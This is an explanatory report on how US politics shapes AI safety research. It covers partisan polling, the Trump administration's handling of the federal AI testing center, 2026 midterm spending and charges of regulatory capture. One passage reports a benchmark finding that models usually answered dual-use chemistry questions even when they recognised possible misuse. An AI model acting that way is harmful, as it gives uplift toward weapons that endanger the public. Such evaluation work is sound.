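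Both teams varied what the message was about but not which party it came from, so their results don't show how trust in AI safety research would change if one party adopted the cause and the other condemned it. The experiments on climate change, vaccines and *Nature* are closer to that situation, although many Americans had already taken sides on those subjects.

### From survey answers to budgets

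Outside a survey, people hear the same label repeatedly and also hear replies to it, so its effect could grow or fade. Even a lasting loss of public trust might not reduce a field's funding. The CDC managers who stopped funding gun research were worried about Congress, and the experiments on *Nature* and climate change did not include anyone in their position.

Public opinion probably matters less when voters aren't paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in five countries ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, and they cite research showing that officials and organized interests have more influence over policy on issues that get little public attention. A label could therefore do more harm by convincing a few committee chairs than by convincing millions of voters.

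Journalists come closer to having this kind of power because they help decide which researchers the public hears from. When Alabrese and colleagues showed similar profiles to 135 journalists from several countries, the journalists rated Republican scientists 33% lower on credibility than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The corresponding drops for Democratic scientists were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size. Many of the journalists were liberal, which may explain the difference. Liberal journalists were nine times less likely to rate a Republican scientist's research favorably than a Democrat's, and conservative journalists were equally biased the other way.

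## Opinion polls on AI risk by party

Polls through November 2026 show that most Democrats and most Republicans worry about AI and want stricter rules for it. The two parties differ much more over President Trump's handling of AI and how much they trust the government to regulate it. Pollsters have rarely asked about the researchers who study AI's risks, so the polls offer only indirect evidence on whether AI safety research has gained the kind of party label that lowered trust in the experiments.

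### Concern evened out, and distrust changed sides

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has the longest series. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans were at first the more worried party. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025.

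Opinion on the government's role changed faster. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, with Trump in office, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt this way, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Democrats were already the more skeptical party in March 2025, two months after Trump's return, when Pew asked a slightly different question and found that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans distrusted the United States to regulate AI. Trump had had little time to make AI policy by then, so many people were probably judging the president more than any policy.

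Republicans and Democrats have diverged in their confidence in American AI companies, though a change of president is a less obvious explanation here. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two years later, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats doubted it. The figure for all adults was 59% both times, so the national total did not show the split.

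The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, shows a similar change. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios reports. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, the large AI company most closely associated with safety research, had a gap of only 1 point in 2026. Earlier that year, it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but this public quarrel had not visibly hurt its standing among Republicans. Many of them may not have noticed it, though. In October, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

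### Before and after September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, and a researcher left Anthropic warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage. At the end of the month he announced that the companies had agreed to voluntary safety measures. This gave Republicans who take their views on AI from the president a clear signal, and polls taken before and after it might show whether they followed it.

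Pollsters asked different questions, and the wording affects the size of the party gap. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy-minded pollster asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between two policies. One required companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The other had no such rules and held users responsible for anything illegal. Among Democrats, 82% chose the first policy, compared with 77% of Republicans, a gap of 5 points.

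That summer, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a more neutral question, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answered "too little," a gap of 22 points. Many Republicans evidently want protection from bioweapons but don't think the government has regulated AI too little overall. The AI Policy Institute also overstates its case when it writes that every oversight measure it tested has more than 65% support among Republicans. In its own figures, 61% of them support government-led standards and 49% support coordinating standards with allies.

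Three later polls have party breakdowns. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16. The Associated Press-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, and Labow reports the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters in early October, and International Business Times reports the results in *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

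| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| The same | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| More concerned than excited (likely voters, different wording) | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 52% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 45% | 38% |
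| The same | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| The same | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% |
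| Favor stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4% | 40% |

Republicans do not seem to have stopped supporting AI rules after Trump spoke against a slowdown, since 61% still wanted stricter ones in October. The question changed between polls, however, which could hide a small drop in support. The best evidence on change over time comes from Annenberg, which interviewed 1,241 people in both of its rounds, but the second round ended in July. It found no statistically significant change in the overall demand for regulation.

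Navigator, a Democratic-aligned pollster, asked the same question before and after Trump's meeting with the companies. The share of Republicans with a favorable view of AI was 55% in December 2025, 47% in September 2026 and 54% in early October. This pattern is consistent with Republicans following the president, but the share among all Americans also rose between September and October, from 42% to 46%, and most people told Navigator they had heard little or nothing about the White House event. People can also view AI favorably and want it tested.

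### Worry, rules, the president and China

The size of the party gap depends on which opinion a poll measures. The largest recent gap in worry was 22 points, in an AP-NORC poll that asked whether AI is developing too fast. Even so, majorities of both parties said it was. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties.

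Much of this worry has little to do with the risks that AI safety researchers study. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that in October 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% feared that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that a Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up *The Terminator*. Between Annenberg's two rounds, opposition to data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, with increases among both Democrats and Republicans, while the share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed.

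Support for AI regulation was bipartisan well before the events of September. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that majorities of all partisan groups wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety. Balara (2026) reports for Fox News, in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, that nearly eight in ten registered voters in May 2026 considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. But a Republican who favors "stricter regulation" in general may still reject the version that Democrats propose.

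The parties differ most on whether they approve of Trump's handling of AI, but Republicans are far from united on it. In mid-September, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans thought his administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, or not taking them seriously at all.

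UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought Trump had handled AI poorly rose 7 points between March and September, to 57%. By November, 26% of registered voters approved of his handling of AI and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. People may disapprove because he has regulated AI too little, because electricity bills are rising, or just because they dislike him, so these figures don't measure support for safety research.

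Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In an AP-NORC poll that offered more choices, 39% trusted neither party, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Navigator found a larger Democratic lead, 32% to 23%, but 44% trusted neither party or were unsure, compared with only 20% on immigration. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also reported a significant Democratic advantage in September. If that advantage grows, Democratic candidates will have a stronger reason to claim AI as their issue, and Republicans may start to associate it with Democrats.

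The hardest of these opinions to measure is whether Americans would support slowing AI development if China did not slow down, because most questions do not mention China. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that in September 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, but respondents could imagine every country slowing down together. In the same poll, 73% prioritized safe development over staying ahead of the rest of the world, but that question did not mention falling behind either.

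In a Quinnipiac University poll from late September, nearly eight in ten people favored slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). At least nearly half must therefore have given both answers. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September Politico poll that asked about this conflict directly. In that poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead. AP-NORC also found Republicans more likely than Democrats to consider competition with China highly important. An opponent of AI safety research who wanted to turn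 Republicans against it would probably do better to argue that it helps China than to deny that AI is dangerous.

### Trust in the researchers

The questions above don't distinguish people's views on AI risk and policy from their views on the researchers. A person can fear AI and still distrust the people who study its dangers, perhaps because AI companies employ many of them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% did not trust the leaders of those companies. Someone can also support compulsory tests while suspecting that the testers are partisan. A Republican who approves of Trump's AI policy may have nothing against researchers who test models for dangerous abilities.

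The AI Policy Institute asked about authorizing the federal AI testing office, which 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported. This suggests that government testing was not strongly associated with either party in June 2026. However, respondents probably knew little about the office, and people can support an office without trusting its staff.

The closest poll is a national panel that asked Americans about "AI scientists" between 2023 and 2025. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared their ratings with those of climate scientists and scientists in general. The ratings covered credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. AI scientists had the lowest overall rating, mainly because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Political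 ideology and media habits predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of the other two groups.

So the public was skeptical of AI scientists but not yet strongly divided over them by politics. But "AI scientists" includes the people who build AI systems, and safety researchers share the complaint about unintended consequences. A low rating for the profession might make the public more willing to listen to its internal critics. The panel also ended before the events of September 2026. To measure trust in safety researchers, a pollster would have to describe their work, ask how much people trust them, and repeat the question over several years alongside one about scientists in general.

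### How long the climate gap took to open

Gallup has long asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In the late 1990s, roughly half of each party thought they had. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so but only about four in ten Republicans, a gap of more than 30 points.

Opinion on AI is not yet as divided by party as opinion on climate change, but it has moved quickly. In Pew's polls, the share of Democrats who were concerned about AI rose 14 points relative to the share of Republicans between 2023 and 2025. That is about 7 points a year, roughly twice the average pace of the climate split, but it closed an existing gap because Republicans had started out more worried. The 9-point gap that the AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 is about what one would expect if this movement had continued. But in Annenberg's polls, the gap between the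 shares of Democrats and Republicans who expected AI to harm the country narrowed slightly during 2026. The polls asked different questions and cover few dates, so it is too early to call this a trend.

The partisan gap on climate is also an uncertain guide to when one might open on AI. If Merkley and Stecula are right, the climate gap followed what politicians said, especially leading Democrats. On AI, politicians within each party were still sending mixed signals in September 2026. Bernie Sanders, a senator on the left, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, were both calling for federal action, while Trump backed fast development.

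## What the US government has said and done about AI safety research

President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and his officials have removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body. They have also kept that body open, given it more testing to do, and asked AI companies to police themselves. On the whole, their words have been harsher than their actions, though some actions are hard to interpret because the government has said little about its reasons.

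### What officials have said

Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about safety. Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety," though he added that this did not mean dropping every concern about it. The speech mainly criticized regulation, which a government can oppose while accepting the results of safety research.

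David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI czar, goes further, blaming alarm about AI on what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex," a well-funded network that includes some former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.) His charge is about who funds and spreads the warnings, so it applies to experiments regardless of how carefully they were done.

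Sacks also argued in September 2026 that if Anthropic and OpenAI really think AI is advancing too fast, they can slow down without using Washington to slow their competitors (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). But a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to one that doesn't.

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google called for a slowdown that month, and Trump responded with an attack of his own. On September 13, during a visit to Ireland, he blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces," without making clear whom he meant.

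The next day, in a series of posts on his social media platform, Truth Social, Trump dismissed the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy," accused Democrats of stoking panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He listed fear of AI as a hoax, alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He also phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was giving an interview on stage, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

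That last remark is a prediction, and plenty of AI researchers would agree with it. Calling the danger a hoax, however, accuses people of lying. Anyone who believes that accusation has no reason to read the research, because they would see it as part of the deception. Trump mainly targeted company heads and Democrats, not the scientists who test models or study their internal computations. Still, a voter who hears that the danger is invented could easily conclude that the people studying it are frauds too.

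The comparison with climate change was a strong party cue, since many Republicans already distrust climate scientists. It was also a bad sign for AI safety research, because the administration has acted on its view of climate science. In April 2025 it dismissed the several hundred scientists who were preparing the next national climate assessment.

Other leading Republicans did not take Trump's position in September. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that AI development must slow down. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk." John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium and warned Congress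 against rushing into rules it did not yet understand, but he did not criticize the research.

Trump soon took a milder line. On September 29 he had nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House and asked for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. By November Trump had also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought the danger entirely imaginary. In his September 14 posts, he was probably objecting more to regulation than to the idea that AI can do harm.

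### What the government has done

The government's actions have been more mixed than its statements. Setbacks for safety work inside the government have often come within weeks of new support for it.

| Date | Setbacks | Support |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | | The Biden administration founds the AI Safety Institute |
| January–March 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's main order on AI; the institute's parent agency drops "AI safety" from an agreement with researchers | Scale AI, a testing company, announces a research partnership with the institute |
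| June–July 2025 | The Commerce Department takes "safety" out of the institute's name | Trump's AI Action Plan calls for research on interpretability and control |
| April–May 2026 | A new director loses the job after four days; the research consortium gets a new name | AI companies sign new testing agreements |
| June 2026 | | Trump orders classified benchmarks; a House committee backs a bill to put the testing body into law |
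| July–August 2026 | The next director resigns; Congress asks why reports have stopped | The parent agency launches an evaluation platform |
| September–October 2026 | | Companies accept a voluntary safety pact; Scale publishes a chemistry benchmark |
| November 2026 | The Associated Press reports that staff answer informally to the White House | The testing body issues draft guidance |

The AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. The institute tested models that companies chose to share, but had no power to block a product. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements to share theirs in August 2024. The institute also brought together a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits to work on testing methods.

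In March 2025 NIST sent the consortium's scientists a revised cooperation agreement. *Wired* reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." The earlier version had encouraged research on models that discriminate by race, gender or age. That research was probably the main target, given the administration's wider campaign against diversity programs. But NIST also deleted "AI safety," which suggests that officials saw it as part of the same political vocabulary. The new agreement did not forbid testing models for dangerous abilities.

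In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security," wording that closely resembles Trump's January order against misinformation research. Yet his department told CAISI to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, much of which the old institute had already been doing.

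### How CAISI became CAISSI

The center's second name change came from a government-wide change in terminology and had little to do with safety. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in all official communications, Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

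CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The exact day is unclear, but news reports in July still used the old name, and on October 28 FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the center as "recently renamed." The change therefore almost certainly resulted from the order and happened within about a month of it. NIST also adopted the new vocabulary quickly elsewhere. It last changed its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, the day after Trump signed the order.

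The rest of the government got the same instruction. A State Department cable applied the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. On November 13, while a fault had grounded every flight in the country, the secretary of homeland security stopped to correct a reporter who had said "AI." Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought the secretary almost seemed to be joking.

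Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the label as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to improve AI's reputation. So the name CAISSI is not evidence of hostility to safety research, although the removal of the word "safety" in 2025 may be. The label could still make the field harder to track. When the NIH reworded grants, minority health research seemed to shrink, and a search of federal records for "AI safety" will now miss work that agencies describe in other words.

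### Directors, the White House and missing reports

The center lost two directors in 2026. The government removed the first in April, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent head in November.

If officials removed the first director because of his connections to AI safety researchers, that would be a clear case of someone losing a post because of the label, but the dates alone are not enough to establish their reason. Fall's resignation is even harder to interpret, since people leave government jobs for many reasons. Whatever the causes, a small office with three heads in four months is poorly placed to defend its work.

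The most serious report came on November 8, 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who withheld their names to protect current staff. Two anonymous sources are not strong evidence, but an informal arrangement may leave no document to confirm it. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the center.

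Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House might alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think working closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. It needs the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more support. Both views could be right, because an office can gain funds and influence while losing the freedom to publish bad news.

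The center had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Three possible explanations fit the timing. The first is political pressure. The second is security. In June Trump had signed an executive order that provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a machine-generated summary that its editors have not yet reviewed. An agency that has measured how well a model can break into computer networks has good reason to keep the details secret. The third is that an acting head with a whole agency to run may have been slow to approve reports.

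The administration has kept more than test results secret. It declined to give the Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The non-profit had sued for the documents, and the two sides had reached an agreement in September. Withholding a method for making a nerve agent protects the public, but it is harder to see how withholding the framework under which companies submit their models does.

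The center can still publish on testing methods, however. On November 24, about two weeks after the Associated Press story, it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft NIST guide open for public comment until February 22. "Uplift" means the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could do alone. The guide does not replace the missing reports, because it covers how to run uplift tests, not how any company's model performed.

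### Safety work under the heading of security

Measuring uplift is a standard part of AI safety research. The Trump administration has supported several projects that do this, and usually describes them as national security work.

The clearest example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the center and published in October 2026. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject. The benchmark has 600 questions, such as how to synthesize a particular protein, whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the questions private so that companies could not train their models on them.

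Scale then tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, the researchers did not find that models refused more often when a question carried a high risk and offered little benefit. Even when a model recognized that an answer might be misused, it usually gave one.

This finding reflects poorly on the industry's safeguards, and it came out of a government partnership a month after Trump called AI warnings a hoax. That is evidence against the idea that officials are suppressing all such research. But Scale announced the results, not the center. The partnership also dates from February 2025, so it is better evidence that the administration is willing to continue existing work than that it wants to start new work.

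The testing agreements of May 2026 are better evidence on that point, because AI companies signed them well after the administration had dropped the word "safety." Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went beyond weapons and hacking to call for research on interpretability and on keeping AI systems under control, which are among the field's central topics. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. The administration evidently did not consider safety research equally unwelcome in 2025, although Trump grouped AI warnings with climate change a year later.

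Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that another project will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. This is weaker evidence of support, because measuring how well a model performs is not the same as measuring how dangerous it is.

Some Republicans in Congress want to make the center permanent. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a commerce secretary who could rename the center could presumably also close it. The committee's vote was an early step and did not provide any money.

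The administration's stated reasons fit this pattern. In the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump attributes America's lead in AI to the talent of its industry and to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." He says he removed constraints that Biden had placed on developers and researchers, and sped up "responsible AI adoption." According to AGORA's summary, the order also sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and directs several departments to prioritize cyber defense. These views are compatible with both rejecting licensing rules and funding tests, as the administration has done.

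Treating safety as a security matter affects which questions the government asks. Officials readily see why they should test whether a model helps with chemical weapons, because they already have agencies that deal with chemical weapons. They have no such established agency for the danger that a model will deceive its developers or escape their control. Trump ridiculed this danger when he talked about robots. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief may take uncontrollable AI seriously, but outside researchers will find it hard to check his conclusions.

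### Grants and jobs

The statements, orders and news reports in this record contain no case of a federal agency canceling a grant or dismissing a researcher because the subject was AI safety. The many grants that the NSF and the NIH ended in 2025 mostly fell under other labels, chiefly diversity and misinformation. There may still have been such cases. Ruling them out would require checking every terminated award, and even that would miss new proposals that an agency quietly turned down.

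The NSF still funds AI research on a large scale. Its page *Super Intelligence* calls the agency a major federal funder of "SI research," but that description does not show how much of the money goes to safety. If a researcher lost support for work on AI fairness, the case would be hard to classify, because some people count fairness as safety and others do not.

### From label to suppression

Of the four steps from label to suppression, naming has clearly happened. The president has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his former AI czar has given the people behind them a collective name. Neither man carefully distinguished researchers from campaigners and company heads, so the label covers the research field but isn't aimed only at it.

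Signs of the next step, the loss of posts and platforms, appear only in one small government office, which has lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports on models. Whether this counts as suppression depends on why it happened, which is still unknown. No loss of funding has been documented. On self-censorship, the former officials who would speak only anonymously were evidently worried about what might happen to their colleagues. Researchers may also have learned from NIST's March 2025 instruction to avoid the phrase "AI safety" when they deal with the government. Finding out how many have changed their topics or wording would take a survey like Kempner's of researchers who study sexual behavior.

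The moves that look like punishment mostly came before Trump's posts, so officials did not simply name an enemy and then punish it. NIST deleted "AI safety" 18 months before the posts, and the center had stopped publishing its reports on models by August, a month before them. The posts were followed by a voluntary safety pact, a commissioned study of AI's risks and a new draft guide to testing. The main exception is the request to report to the White House, which could lead to either more support or more control. If the center publishes an unfavorable report on an American company's model while that arrangement is in place, fears about its independence will look exaggerated.

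## Accusations that AI safety serves a party, a company or a foreign power

President Trump says warnings about AI are a hoax, which implies that somebody gains from spreading them. His allies and other critics have variously named the Democratic Party, the leading AI companies, the effective altruism movement and China. Each accusation starts from something true, usually about money or jobs, but the accusers rarely dispute a research finding.

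### The Democratic Party

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has also given heavily to Democrats. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reports that critics see a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy, and that Coefficient was considering a $1 billion push on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, both joined Anthropic. A Republican might reasonably suspect that the company wants the rules Biden wanted.

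*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, so some people doing technical work were also political donors.

Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million from super PACs that favor stronger rules and $27.9 million from those that favor lighter ones. The $44.4 million includes money from "populist" groups, which object mainly to the industry's power.

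| Network | Who is behind it | Results in the November election |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (stronger rules) | Anthropic, some of its researchers and other donors | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance (stronger rules) | Tech workers, and unions of teachers and professors | All five candidates it opposed lost, four of them Republicans |
| Tomorrow Together (stronger rules) | Led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and a colleague | All six candidates it opposed lost, all Republicans |
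| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |

The industry side had more money than it spent. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First Action, the non-profit in the Public First network, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave that non-profit $40 million in all. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. That condition may have limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs lets it spend more of its remaining money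 on candidates.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who largely agreed with him about AI. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and then promised to pursue the same AI agenda, Fortune (2026) reports.

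Elsewhere, the two sides did not divide neatly by party either. Stan reports that Public First and Leading the Future each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won. In Michigan, an industry-friendly group spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers, the Republican who had called for AI development to slow down. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and that party predicted a member's position only on data centers.

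But nearly all of Public First's winners in the close races were Democrats, probably more because Democrats did well that year than because of AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has an interest in claiming credit, but its newsletter, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says it is unclear how much AI affected the results, since voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran more often than AI.

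The accusation of partisanship was a poor description of where the money went, but some safety advocates are now making it more accurate. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Axios that opposing Trump on AI was "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into." If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, Republican voters may react against this kind of cue. Some Republicans want their party to compete on the issue instead. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argues that his party lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's voluntary accord with the companies into law (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*).

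Moskovitz's politics are a reason to examine how Coefficient chooses its grants, but they don't affect whether a particular model can explain how to make a nerve agent.

### The leading AI companies

In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen argued that AI safety serves companies, using a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists in the United States wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the ban because it closed their legal competitors that day. Andreessen cast safety researchers as the Baptists and some AI executives as the bootleggers. Economists call the result regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading firms. In 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

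This argument doesn't require the researchers to be dishonest, because companies that profit from regulation benefit most when its advocates are sincere. It depends on regulation taking a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. If a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million loses 20%. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, also can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a user who misuses it. Critics warn that the safety push will sideline American companies that favor open models, according to *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026). A general slowdown could also preserve the leading companies' advantage.

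Lawmakers can partly answer the accusation that AI safety rules favor large companies by exempting smaller ones. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it covers Anthropic and OpenAI but not most start-ups. It still covers large companies that release open models, such as Meta, and a future legislature could lower the threshold.

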